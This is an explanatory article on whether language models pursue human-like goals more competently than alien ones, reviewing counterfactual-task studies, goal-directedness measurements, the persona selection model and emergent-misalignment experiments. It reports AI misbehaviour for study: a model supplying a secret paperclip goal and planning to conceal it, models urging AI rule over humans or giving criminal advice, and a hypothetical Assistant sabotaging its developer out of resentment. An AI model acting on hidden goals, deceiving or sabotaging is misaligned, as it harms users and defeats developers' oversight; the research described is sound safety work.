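# Do AI models pursue human-like goals better than alien ones, and would that make misaligned goals safer?

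## What makes a goal human-typical or alien to a language model

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that developers train to predict how a text continues. People wrote nearly all of the training text, and it is full of real people and fictional characters pursuing goals such as a promotion, revenge, a cure or a quiet life. AI safety researchers worry that training may also give a model a *misaligned* goal, one its developers did not intend, and that a capable model might seriously harm people by pursuing it. But if a model learned how to pursue goals from human writing, it may be good at pursuing the goals people write about and poor at pursuing goals nobody has ever had. Whether that would make misaligned goals less dangerous depends on which kind a misaligned model would have.

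### Where a model's goals and skills come from

In *pre-training*, the first of two main phases of training, developers run the network over an enormous body of documents and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Good predictions can depend on understanding the people in a text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants himself. To write it, a model has to keep track of what each of them believes, wants and is likely to do. So pre-training already teaches the model a good deal about goals, through text about people who have them.

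*Post-training* turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers train the network further on dialogues between a user and an assistant to make the assistant's replies more helpful and less harmful. Much of this work uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the network's numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This process doesn't need human examples to copy. GPT-2 and other early models were trained only to predict text, while newer ones also train on computer-generated mathematics problems and on the verdicts of other AI models, as *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* points out. That page, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also warns that predicting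 many people takes different machinery from being one.

### Any goal in principle, some goals better in practice

The older literature on AI risk did not distinguish between goals a machine would pursue well and goals it would pursue badly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard reason in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he argued for the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to another goal. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. He allowed for unusual exceptions, such as an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. He also noted that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it does not imply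 that anyone could easily build a superintelligence with whatever goal they liked.

The *competence asymmetry* is the claim that a language model pursues human-typical goals better than alien goals of equal difficulty. A *human-typical* goal is one that people or characters in human text often have and are often shown pursuing. An *alien* goal is one with little or no precedent in human text. The claim covers only agents produced by training on human text, a much smaller set than the orthogonality thesis covers. It could be true of every existing language model without contradicting that thesis, since some other kind of machine might show no such gap.

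A fair comparison needs two goals of equal difficulty, meaning that they would take a competent and willing agent the same effort. Running a lemonade stand is easier than terraforming Mars, so if a model does better at the lemonade stand, that is not evidence about the effect of precedent. Even when difficulty is matched, a model that does worse at the alien goal may be unable to plan for it, or able but unwilling. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures the second possibility separately. It defines goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal, and most of the models it tested fell short of full use. The distinction matters for safety because more training might fix unwillingness much faster than inability.

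Francis Heylighen (2026) thinks the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he argues that a model picks each next step because it is plausible given everything people have written, and that such plausibility mixes knowledge with values. He suggests that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will never propose feeding people into the machinery, even if it knows a technique that could turn living tissue into paperclips. He also argues that forcing one goal on the model and overriding all the rest would make it a less adaptable and less intelligent planner, even at the chosen goal, because its learned values narrow an endless list of options down to the few worth considering.

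The paperclip prompt is weaker evidence than Heylighen takes it to be, because it tests a request to a model whose values are still in place. Those values are not very robust. Marks and colleagues review experiments in which training a model to write insecure code was enough to make it express wishes to harm people. Heylighen's point about the forced goal is more interesting because it amounts to an argument for a strong competence asymmetry, though he supports it with reasoning about search rather than an experiment.

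### Three ways to be alien

Human-typical goals can be harmful. Conquest and revenge have as much precedent in text as raising a child, and a misaligned goal may well be one of these. We call a misaligned goal of this kind *human-shaped*. "Alien" is a vaguer term, because a goal can lack precedent in what the agent wants, in the concepts needed to state the goal, or in the actions needed to reach it.

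Bostrom imagines an AI whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island. The goal is alien because hardly anybody, real or fictional, has organised a life around it, though it is easy to understand. A model with this goal could still follow human precedent in nearly everything else, since counting the sand would take money, permits, boats and assistants. Bostrom also proposes *instrumental convergence*, the idea that a wide range of final goals call for the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence. If so, a strange final goal soon breaks down into familiar tasks, and the asymmetry between human-like and alien goals might show only in whether the model keeps pursuing the final goal.

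A goal can be alien because of the concepts it involves, and inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, the success of one's genes, including the copies in relatives) is an example from biology. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, but it could not give people the goal of maximising their inclusive genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a November 2025 essay by Carlsmith, contrasts this with language models, which learn concepts like honesty and helpfulness early, from text. This makes those concepts more likely to structure what the models want. A goal with alien concepts would instead point at some regularity in the training data that no language has a word for. A model with such a goal could not draw on written advice about it, and might have trouble even telling whether it had succeeded.

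A model can pursue an ordinary human goal through actions no human has ever taken. For example, it might try to keep a company solvent by running a thousand copies of itself with no shared memory. Marks and colleagues list coordinating with many copies of oneself and being comfortable without lasting memory among the traits that rarely appear in fiction. They think developers should probably write such traits into the training data deliberately. A model that was bad at acting in these unfamiliar ways would be slower at pursuing human-typical goals too, so the weakness would offer some protection whatever the model's goal, until developers trained it away.

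### The paperclip maximiser is a familiar character

The most famous alien goal in the literature is making paperclips. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence with only this goal, which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He meant the goal to be arbitrary. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), an encyclopedia-style entry, says the example is appealing because nobody is likely to build such a thing and because paperclips lack the emotional associations of curing cancer or winning wars.

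Making paperclips was a reasonable example of an alien goal in 2003. Since then, people have retold the story so often that it has become part of what language models learn about AI. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, what set it apart from other AI assistants. They also wrote the start of its private reasoning, a half-sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model filled in "making paperclips", reasoned about how to keep the subject from coming up, and then gave a bland and helpful answer. They report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's post-training encouraged this goal, so stories about AI are the likelier source.

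The paperclip maximiser is bizarre but has ample precedent, so it would be a poor example of an alien goal in a test. A better example might be keeping the number of open windows in Lisbon as close as possible to the number of unread letters in Oslo. The Claude result is also limited, because it came after a leading half-sentence and concerns what the model wrote about itself. Text about paperclip maximisers contains many declarations of intent but few workable instructions for getting from an office computer to a planet of factories, so a model may state the goal fluently and still be bad at pursuing it.

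### Goals in the prompt and goals in the weights

Researchers usually test how well a model pursues a goal by writing the goal into its instructions. This is a *prompted goal*. The safety worry is about *trained-in goals*, which a model acquires through training, whether or not anyone intended it. *What goals will AIs have?*, a survey of hypotheses about future AI agents, describes a tiny network trained to find a piece of cheese in virtual mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere towards the top right. When researchers moved it elsewhere, the network went past it towards the top-right corner. Nobody had intended that goal, and no one could have spotted it during training, because heading for the corner and heading for the cheese had looked the same.

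Results on prompted goals may not carry over to goals trained into a model's weights. A prompted goal competes with habits from post-training, and a model may pursue it weakly for that reason alone. A prompted goal can also lose influence during a long task. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language model agents, found that the longer agents had spent on an instrumental phase of the work, the further the goals they stated at the end of a run departed from their instructions. When the drift came only from the switch of goals, the agents mostly reported a blend of the original goal and a competing one. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are old by now, but instructions could lose influence in any long history. A goal in the weights need not fade in the same way. The training that put it there may also have given the model practice at pursuing it, as the maze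 network had practice at reaching the corner.

These considerations suggest that prompting a model with an alien goal understates how competently it would pursue that goal if it were trained in. But prompting could also overstate this competence, because a prompt states the goal explicitly, while a model with a trained-in goal may have no clear representation of it to plan from. Testers can also only prompt a model with goals they can put into words, so these experiments leave out goals built on alien concepts.

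Testing the goals a model learned in training directly is harder, because researchers must first identify them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with misaligned goals may look competent, compliant or even helpful, since good behaviour can serve those goals.

### A sum over goals

The discussion so far has covered both which goals training is likely to produce and how well a model would pursue each. A simple formula separates these two questions. It is illustrative, and all the numbers that follow are invented.

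Expected harm = the sum, over all misaligned goals, of P(goal acquired) × competence at it × harm if achieved

Suppose a model has a misaligned goal, which is alien with probability 0.9 and human-shaped with probability 0.1, and achieving either kind would do one unit of harm. The model has a 0.1 chance of achieving an alien goal and a 0.9 chance of achieving a human-shaped one. Each kind then contributes 0.09 units of expected harm (0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9), even though human-shaped goals are much rarer. If the chance of achieving an alien goal rises to 0.5 and nothing else changes, alien goals contribute 0.45 units and the total expected harm triples from 0.18 to 0.54.

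However, harm may not be proportional to competence. A plot to seize a data centre that is one-tenth competent would probably fail and be noticed, rather than do a tenth of the harm. If serious harm requires some minimum competence and occurs in full above that level, the sums change a great deal. The alien contribution comes first in each cell below.

| When harm occurs | Competence at alien goals 0.1 | Competence at alien goals 0.5 |
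|---|---|---|
| In proportion to competence | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.45 + 0.09 = 0.54 |
| Only at competence 0.4 or more | 0 + 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00 |
| Only at competence 0.6 or more | 0 + 0.10 = 0.10 | 0 + 0.10 = 0.10 |

If there is a threshold, the same improvement in the model may change nothing or almost everything, depending on whether the model crosses it. An observer who does not know where the threshold is gets little warning.

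The asymmetry is reassuring only if models are bad at pursuing alien goals, and remain so, and if human-like goals are rare. The second condition is easy to overlook. If competence stays at 0.1 for alien goals and 0.9 for human-like ones, but the two kinds of goal are equally likely, the proportional total is 0.50, nearly as bad as the case in which the model got much better at alien goals. Someone can therefore accept the asymmetry and still find it worrying because they think human-like goals are more likely.

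There is little evidence on how likely each kind of goal is, and it is mixed. *What goals will AIs have?* lists candidates including the developers' written rules, a distorted version of those rules, a high score for its own sake, and proxies that happened to correlate with a high score in training. The proxies include power and resources, which are among the most human-typical goals. Pursuing a high score also has human precedent, as when teachers teach to the test. A proxy such as reaching the top-right corner of a maze has almost no human precedent.

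Carlsmith wrote in late 2025 that he had yet to see an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a strange goal; the misbehaviour on record mostly served aims that people can recognise, such as finishing the task. But he thought it quite plausible that the models' motives would look alien to anyone who really understood them. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models choose their own goals in a laboratory learning task. People explored gradually and differed from one another, while most of the models either exploited a single solution or did surprisingly badly. Choosing goals in one such task is very different from acquiring a final goal in training, but the result is evidence against assuming that human text produces human choices.

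The example set the formula's probability and competence separately, but in a real model they may move together. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues holds that training mostly selects among characters that a language model learned from text. If so, the goals a model is most likely to acquire are also the ones it has seen pursued most often. If reinforcement learning instils an alien goal by rewarding thousands of successful steps towards it, the model also gets practice at pursuing that goal. The reassuring reading holds only if training tends to produce goals that it has not taught the model to pursue.

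## How the gap was first measured, and what the tests leave out

The first careful evidence that language models do worse at unfamiliar tasks came in 2023, from experiments with ciphers, number bases and altered card games. Researchers compared common tasks with rare ones that looked about as hard, and the models nearly always did better on the common ones. The researchers did not give the models different goals.

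### Common and rare versions of the same task

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) borrows from biology the idea that we can understand an animal by looking at the problem it evolved to solve. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, store thousands of seeds in the ground and retrieve them months later. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which are related birds that depend much less on stored seeds. Language models are first trained to predict the next word of internet text, so they should do better on tasks that are common in that text than on rarer tasks that are no more complex.

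Their main example was the shift cipher, which encodes a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?", which the reader decodes by moving each letter back one place. There are 25 possible shifts, and the same procedure works for all of them, but people mostly write about shifts of one, three and 13. A shift of one is the natural choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used a shift of three, and online forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. In a large collection of web text, rot-13 was about 60 times as common as a shift of two.

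McCoy and colleagues encoded 100 sentences from a news site using every alphabet shift from 1 to 25 places. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the shift and an example, then asked for the original sentence. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three, about 50% with a shift of 13, and below 3% with any other shift. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with the other shifts. Difficulty seems unlikely to explain GPT-4's results, since it could usually decode shifts of one and three but almost never a shift of two.

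Frequency does not explain everything either. Rot-13 was by far the most common shift in the web text, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on shifts of one and three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents. Counting back 13 places is also more work than counting back one, so difficulty may also have contributed.

They found the same pattern in all seven pairs, although two of the differences were not statistically significant for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 correctly joined the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but the second letters only 3% of the time. It got 33% of its answers right when multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but none right when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

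The sorting experiment has the best control. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. To test whether sorting backwards is simply harder, the researchers also asked for lists of numbers in ascending and descending order, which are mentioned about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%.

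Unusual answers also caused trouble, even when the task was a common one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages when the hidden sentence was an ordinary one, but 13% when it was something like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message. The second measures how likely that answer is as text, regardless of the message. If a model could decode the cipher perfectly, only one answer would fit and the second factor would not matter. When its decoding is uncertain, several answers remain possible and it tends to give the most ordinary one. With a rare shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

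This may matter more for goals than the cipher scores do. An agent with an alien goal will sometimes be unsure what the goal requires next, and it might drift towards what an ordinary agent would do. The cipher experiments are only suggestive here, because decoding a sentence doesn't involve choosing what to aim for.

### Familiar tasks under altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues took 11 kinds of task and changed a rule in each, but kept the general method of reasoning the same. The simplest case is addition. In base 10, people carry a one when a column reaches ten, but in base 9, which has no digit 9, they carry when it reaches nine. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, they first add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine with three left over, so they write 3 and carry 1. Then 2, 3 and the carried 1 make 6, so the answer is 63 instead of 62.

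A model could get base-9 sums wrong because it ignored the instruction to use base 9. To test for this, Wu and colleagues added comprehension checks, such as asking which number comes after a given one in base 9. GPT-4 passed that check 90% of the time, but its accuracy on 1,000 two-digit sums fell from 100% in base 10 to 23.4% in base 9. When the prompt also told it to think step by step, it scored 98.2% in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9.

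The drops were large on most of the other tasks too. These are some of GPT-4's scores with the step-by-step instruction.

| Task | Altered rule | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a Python program returns | Lists start at position 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
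| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | The numbers on the cards must be mixed | 100% | 61.0% |
| Recalling a note from a famous melody | A key other than C major | 64.3% | 44.9% |

On the chess task, guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4 had almost no ability left. Yet the four models Wu and colleagues tested (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2) mostly scored above chance on the altered tasks. Models that did better under the usual rules also tended to do better under the altered ones. The researchers conclude that the models had some general skill, along with habits that worked only under the usual rules.

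The models also handled common alterations better than rare ones. All the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. PaLM-2 even got better at placing objects on a map when the researchers swapped north and south. They suggest this is because some programming libraries use an upside-down vertical axis.

The gap also shrank with very little practice. When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, against 99.9% in base 10. This cut the gap from about 60 points to less than 12 without further training. If gaps between goals behave the same way, an agent that could recognise its own successes might close much of the gap by working on an alien goal for a while. GPT-4 was also a 2023 model, and researchers have since run McCoy and colleagues' tests on reasoning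 models such as OpenAI's o1.

### When one missing skill spoils the whole task

A model can fail a strange task because of one small part of it. This became important in a dispute about analogies. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had reported that GPT-3 could solve analogy puzzles without examples to learn from. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that it was repeating its training data, and tested it on puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet. GPT-3 did much worse. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found a similar drop. Their later study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), compared people with GPT models on alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place, and adopted comprehension checks like those of Wu and colleagues.

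Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled puzzles also test counting. In one of them, "q a h v" becomes "q a h m", and the solver has to change "k w b f" in the same way. The shuffled alphabet contains the runs "v g m" and "f z t". The last letter moves two places, from v to m, so f becomes t and the answer is "k w b t". A solver that understands the analogy will still get this wrong if it miscounts letters, and language models of that period were bad at counting.

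They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code. Nobody told it to use code for counting, but it usually did, looking up each letter's position and then working out the rule. GPT-4 without code did clearly worse than people on the same puzzles, but with code it did about as well. It also matched people on a freshly shuffled alphabet, so it had probably not memorised the published puzzles. In one group of ten puzzles it got nine wrong, all without using code to check how far apart the letters were.

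Some of the improvement, however, may have come from extra room to reason rather than from the code. GPT-4 without code was told to give only the answer, with no explanation, while GPT-4 with code could reason at length before answering. The model with code also attempted only 120 puzzles and got 50 wrong, so "human level" here means level with people who found the puzzles hard.

Webb and colleagues' 2025 reply in *PNAS Nexus* is still a good warning about alien goals. If an agent does badly at an alien goal because it keeps losing count of something, its failure is not much of a safeguard, since a few lines of code could fix the counting and developers routinely let agents run code.

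### A rare task is not an alien goal

In all these experiments, the model's goal was to give the user the right answer, and only the procedure changed between conditions. Jealousy is a very typical human motive, but a jealous employee who wants to hide messages from a rival might use an unusual procedure, such as a shift cipher of two. Bostrom's imagined AI that only wants to count the sand on Boracay has an alien goal, but it could do nearly all its sums in base 10.

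Pursuing a goal also takes abilities that a cipher does not test. An agent has to decide what to do next without being given a procedure, notice when a plan has failed, and keep going for a long time despite other demands on its attention. A model could be very good at base 9 and still abandon an alien goal after an hour, or be very bad at base 9 and pursue an alien goal persistently by ordinary means.

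The experiments are more useful as evidence about the separate steps of a plan. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each must succeed on the first try. If the agent succeeds at familiar steps 98% of the time and at rare steps 39% of the time (roughly GPT-4's scores in base 10 and base 9), a plan made only of familiar steps works 82% of the time. One rare step lowers that to about 33%, and two lower it to 13%. So an alien goal could be much harder to achieve even if most of the plan is ordinary. But agents can often check their work and try again, which would help most with the rare steps.

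Rarity is also hard to separate from difficulty. People do easy, useful things more often than hard, useless ones, so they write about them more. Wu and colleagues tried to choose altered tasks that were as hard as the originals, but they admit this was not always possible. Base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of, and sums in base 9 come out slightly longer on average. A musician asked for a note from a melody in an unusual key might first recall it in the usual key and then convert it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues add that there may be no objective measure of difficulty.

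This problem is worse for goals, because people have arranged the world around the goals they have. Someone who wants to make a profit can hire an accountant and borrow from a bank, but no such help exists for someone who wants the number of open windows in Lisbon to match the number of unread letters in Oslo. Any agent would find the second goal harder, even one that was not trained on human text. The extra difficulty might well limit the harm an AI with such a goal could do, but it is not evidence of a competence asymmetry, which concerns goals of equal difficulty.

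### Measuring how much of its ability a model uses

Even a fair comparison of scores would not show whether a model lacked the skills for the alien goal or failed to use them. To separate the two, Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, test a model on the parts of a task, predict how well it would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully, and compare the prediction with what it actually does:

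Goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)

The random score is what an agent would get by choosing its actions at random. A result of 1 means the model used all its relevant ability, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A weak model can get a 1 on a task it does badly if it does as well as its skills allow.

The tasks take place in a simple text world with three to five blocks. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks. It doesn't know the blocks' heights, but it can measure them as often as it likes, and each reading has a random error of around a tenth of the block's height. To predict the model's score, the researchers first record its errors on a separate task where it only has to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate 10,000 attempts by an agent that makes errors of that size, picks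 the two blocks that seem tallest and stacks them. The average height of the simulated towers is the predicted score.

In another task, the model knows the blocks' heights and must divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third version, the model must build those towers one action at a time, while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and unrelated Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines all of this with unknown heights.

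Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. The most common failing was careless measurement. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then built a poor pair of towers anyway. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still scored well below its predicted score.

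This failing is different from a lack of skill. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers when that was its only task, but on the larger task it did no better than models that were worse at building. The researchers also tested whether long conversations were to blame by giving Gemini models the parts of a task one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length was not the main problem.

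An example with invented numbers shows why the measure matters for the competence asymmetry. Suppose a model scores 80 on a familiar goal and 45 on an alien one, and that acting at random would score zero on both. Suppose also that its skills on the separate parts predict scores of 90 and 50, respectively. Then it used 89% of its ability (80/90) on the familiar goal and 90% (45/50) on the alien one. It pursued both goals almost equally fully, so the 35-point gap between its scores comes from its skills and is not evidence that it pursued the alien goal less hard.

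If the predicted score for the alien goal had been 85, the same score of 45 would mean the model used only 53% of its ability. Most of the shortfall would then come from unwillingness, which more training might fix quickly.

The measure has weaknesses. If a model is also careless on the separate parts, the researchers will underestimate its skill, and it will seem more goal-directed than it is. An apparent lack of effort may also be a habit from post-training, such as keeping answers short. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. If it is, it might carry over to alien goals, but the study didn't test any, because all its goals were ordinary instructions about blocks.

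### What a fair test would need

A fair test would keep the environment the same, match the difficulty and change only the goal. For example, a model could run a simulated office building by text commands. In one version, its goal would be to keep the temperature at the thermostat setting, and in the other, to keep the number of open windows equal to the number of unread letters in the post room. The building, commands and time limit would be identical, and both targets would change equally often and take the same number of commands to correct. The designers could check that the difficulty matches by running a simple control program, which should score the same on both goals.

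The researchers would also need to check that the model understands each goal. They could show it two states of the building and ask which one serves the goal better. They would then test the skills separately, as Everitt and colleagues did, and use the results to predict a score for each goal. If the predicted scores differed, the model would be less skilled at one goal. If only the actual scores differed, it would be using less of its skill on one of them. One pair of goals could easily mislead, so the test would need dozens of pairs, along with some long runs to see whether the model eventually stops pursuing the alien goal.

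None of these studies meets this standard. McCoy and colleagues and Wu and colleagues matched difficulty as well as they could, but they compared tasks rather than goals. Everitt and colleagues measured how fully models pursued their goals, but did not compare familiar goals with alien ones. A grid world, the setting of a 2026 study of language model agents, would make difficulty easier to match, because a program can calculate the shortest route to any square. A test in a grid world would still cover only prompted goals. To learn about trained-in goals, researchers could train two copies of a model equally, one on each goal, then compare them in a building that neither has seen.

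## The view that misaligned goals would be human-shaped and pursued well

Nobody has yet run that comparison, so the people who expect misaligned goals to be human-shaped argue from how language models acquire goals. They think training selects a kind of character that the model has already learned from text, and that the character's goals come with it. A misaligned model would then probably pursue a goal that people have often had, and its training text would include a great deal about how to achieve it.

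### How training picks a character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic make the fullest case that misaligned goals would be human-shaped in their persona selection model. Their account starts with pre-training, when an AI model learns to simulate the many speakers in its training text. These simulated speakers, called *personas*, include real people, fictional characters, and AI systems.

Post-training then works on one persona, the Assistant, which is the character that replies to the user. At first the model has only vague expectations of the Assistant, who could turn out to be helpful, rude or manipulative. When developers train the model to give a certain answer, they strengthen the characters who would plausibly give it and weaken the ones who wouldn't. Bayes' rule captures the idea:

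P(character | answers) ∝ P(answers | character) × P(character)

The first factor on the right is how likely the character is to give those answers, and the second is how likely the character was before taking the answers into account.

Suppose developers train a model on coding answers with undisclosed security holes. Three kinds of programmer could have written these answers. Say, with invented numbers, that a careful programmer would write such an answer 1% of the time, a careless one 20% of the time and a saboteur 90% of the time.

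| Insecure answers so far | Careful | Careless | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 67.6% | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 17.2% | 82.7% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

The probability that the writer is a saboteur starts at one in a thousand. Five bad answers make it almost certain, because hardly anyone else would give all five. If the user had asked for insecure code, a careful programmer would have written it too, so the answers wouldn't be evidence either way. A training method called inoculation prompting is based on this idea. Marks and colleagues don't think training is literally this calculation, and they consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

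The mechanism isn't specific to bad behaviour. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38. The old names had apparently suggested a speaker from the 19th century.

Post-training could instead build new machinery for pursuing goals. Networks that start with random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning, without human games to copy. Marks and colleagues think this is less likely in a language model, because by the end of pre-training it can already simulate agents with many different goals in many different circumstances. Adapting that ability to give the Assistant a new goal is much easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. Developers also mostly reward behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could produce. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse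 to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses in different vertebrates rather than adding a second set.

The evidence on how much post-training adds is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in pre-training text, which fits McCoy and colleagues' results on unusual shift ciphers. In another, small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Studies of the networks' internal activity mostly suggest that post-trained models reuse features (patterns of activity that often stand for a concept) learned in pre-training. One compared models before and after post-training and found that under 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier for researchers to interpret, in which case studies like this would exaggerate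 how much models reuse.

### The traits behind a dangerous goal

If a model's goals come from characters, its bad goals should come from them too. Marks and colleagues infer that dangerous behaviour would come from traits such as "ambition, megalomania, paranoia, or resentment" rather than from unpredictable alien drives.

They describe one way resentment could arise. People generally think they deserve moral consideration, so a model may simulate an Assistant that thinks it deserves this too, whether or not it does. If the Assistant also believes that humans have made it do menial work without its consent, the model may predict that the Assistant would resent them. The Assistant might then sabotage its developer out of revenge, even though training never rewarded revenge.

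They present the claim about traits as good news. Developers who expect ambition or deceit can look for these traits inside the network, because pre-training text contains many examples for comparison. They don't claim that an ambitious Assistant would be good at gaining power. They are also unsure how complete their account is, since a model might have some agency outside any persona.

No human has the secret paperclip goal that Claude Opus 4 supplied, but the goal still fits this account because it belongs to a familiar fictional AI. The model also planned to hide the goal in an ordinary way, by keeping the conversation on the user's interests.

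### What models turn into when researchers train them to misbehave

The best evidence for the persona account comes from experiments on *emergent misalignment*, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues, who introduced the term, trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, then asked them about unrelated subjects (abstract quoted in Willison 2025). The models gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and said that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that one misaligned model, when asked for three philosophical thoughts, replied that AIs are inherently superior to humans and should rule the world.

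The only obvious link between insecure code and enslaving people is that a malicious person might favour both. Quanta Magazine mentions that numbers with superstitious associations and advice about extreme sports also set off the effect.

The bad characters seem to be available before developers have defined a good one. Researchers tested base models, which have been through pre-training only. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the work, the speaker reports that base models showed the effect too, and were even more misaligned than post-trained models on the same test. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that post-training gives models an idea of good behaviour and the insecure code reverses it.

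In early results on small models, only 6% of answers were misaligned and only 69% were coherent, so it was hard to say the models had taken on any character. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used three new datasets to train small models that were misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time. They also found emergent misalignment in a model with only half a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

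In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a team at OpenAI looked for the character inside the network. They trained versions of GPT-4o to give wrong answers in a single field, such as car maintenance. When they asked the car-maintenance version for quick ways to make money, its first three ideas were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The team then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features. They trained it on the base model's activity because they suspected that the important features had formed in pre-training. One feature became much more active after training on wrong answers than on right ones. In the internet text they searched, the passages that activated it most were mainly quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a Nazi war criminal and a fictional villain.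 They named it the "misaligned persona" feature, and Marks and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature.

To test whether the feature causes the behaviour, the team changed its strength. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and stronger amplification produced more of them, although some answers became incoherent or stopped abruptly. Suppressing it in the misaligned versions reduced their bad behaviour. The version trained on insecure code became almost normal, but the one trained on bad legal information improved less. So the feature is a cause of emergent misalignment but probably not the only one.

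The team also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving wrong information or insecure code, and in its written reasoning it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona". Reinforcement learning gives a model a score but no character to imitate, so the persona must have come from the model itself.

### What misaligned models say they want

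A model that gives bad answers may not have a goal at all, so it helps to ask the model about its aims. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, did this with three sizes of GPT-4.1. They trained some copies on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They later trained the same copies on correct answers or secure code to see whether this reversed the change.

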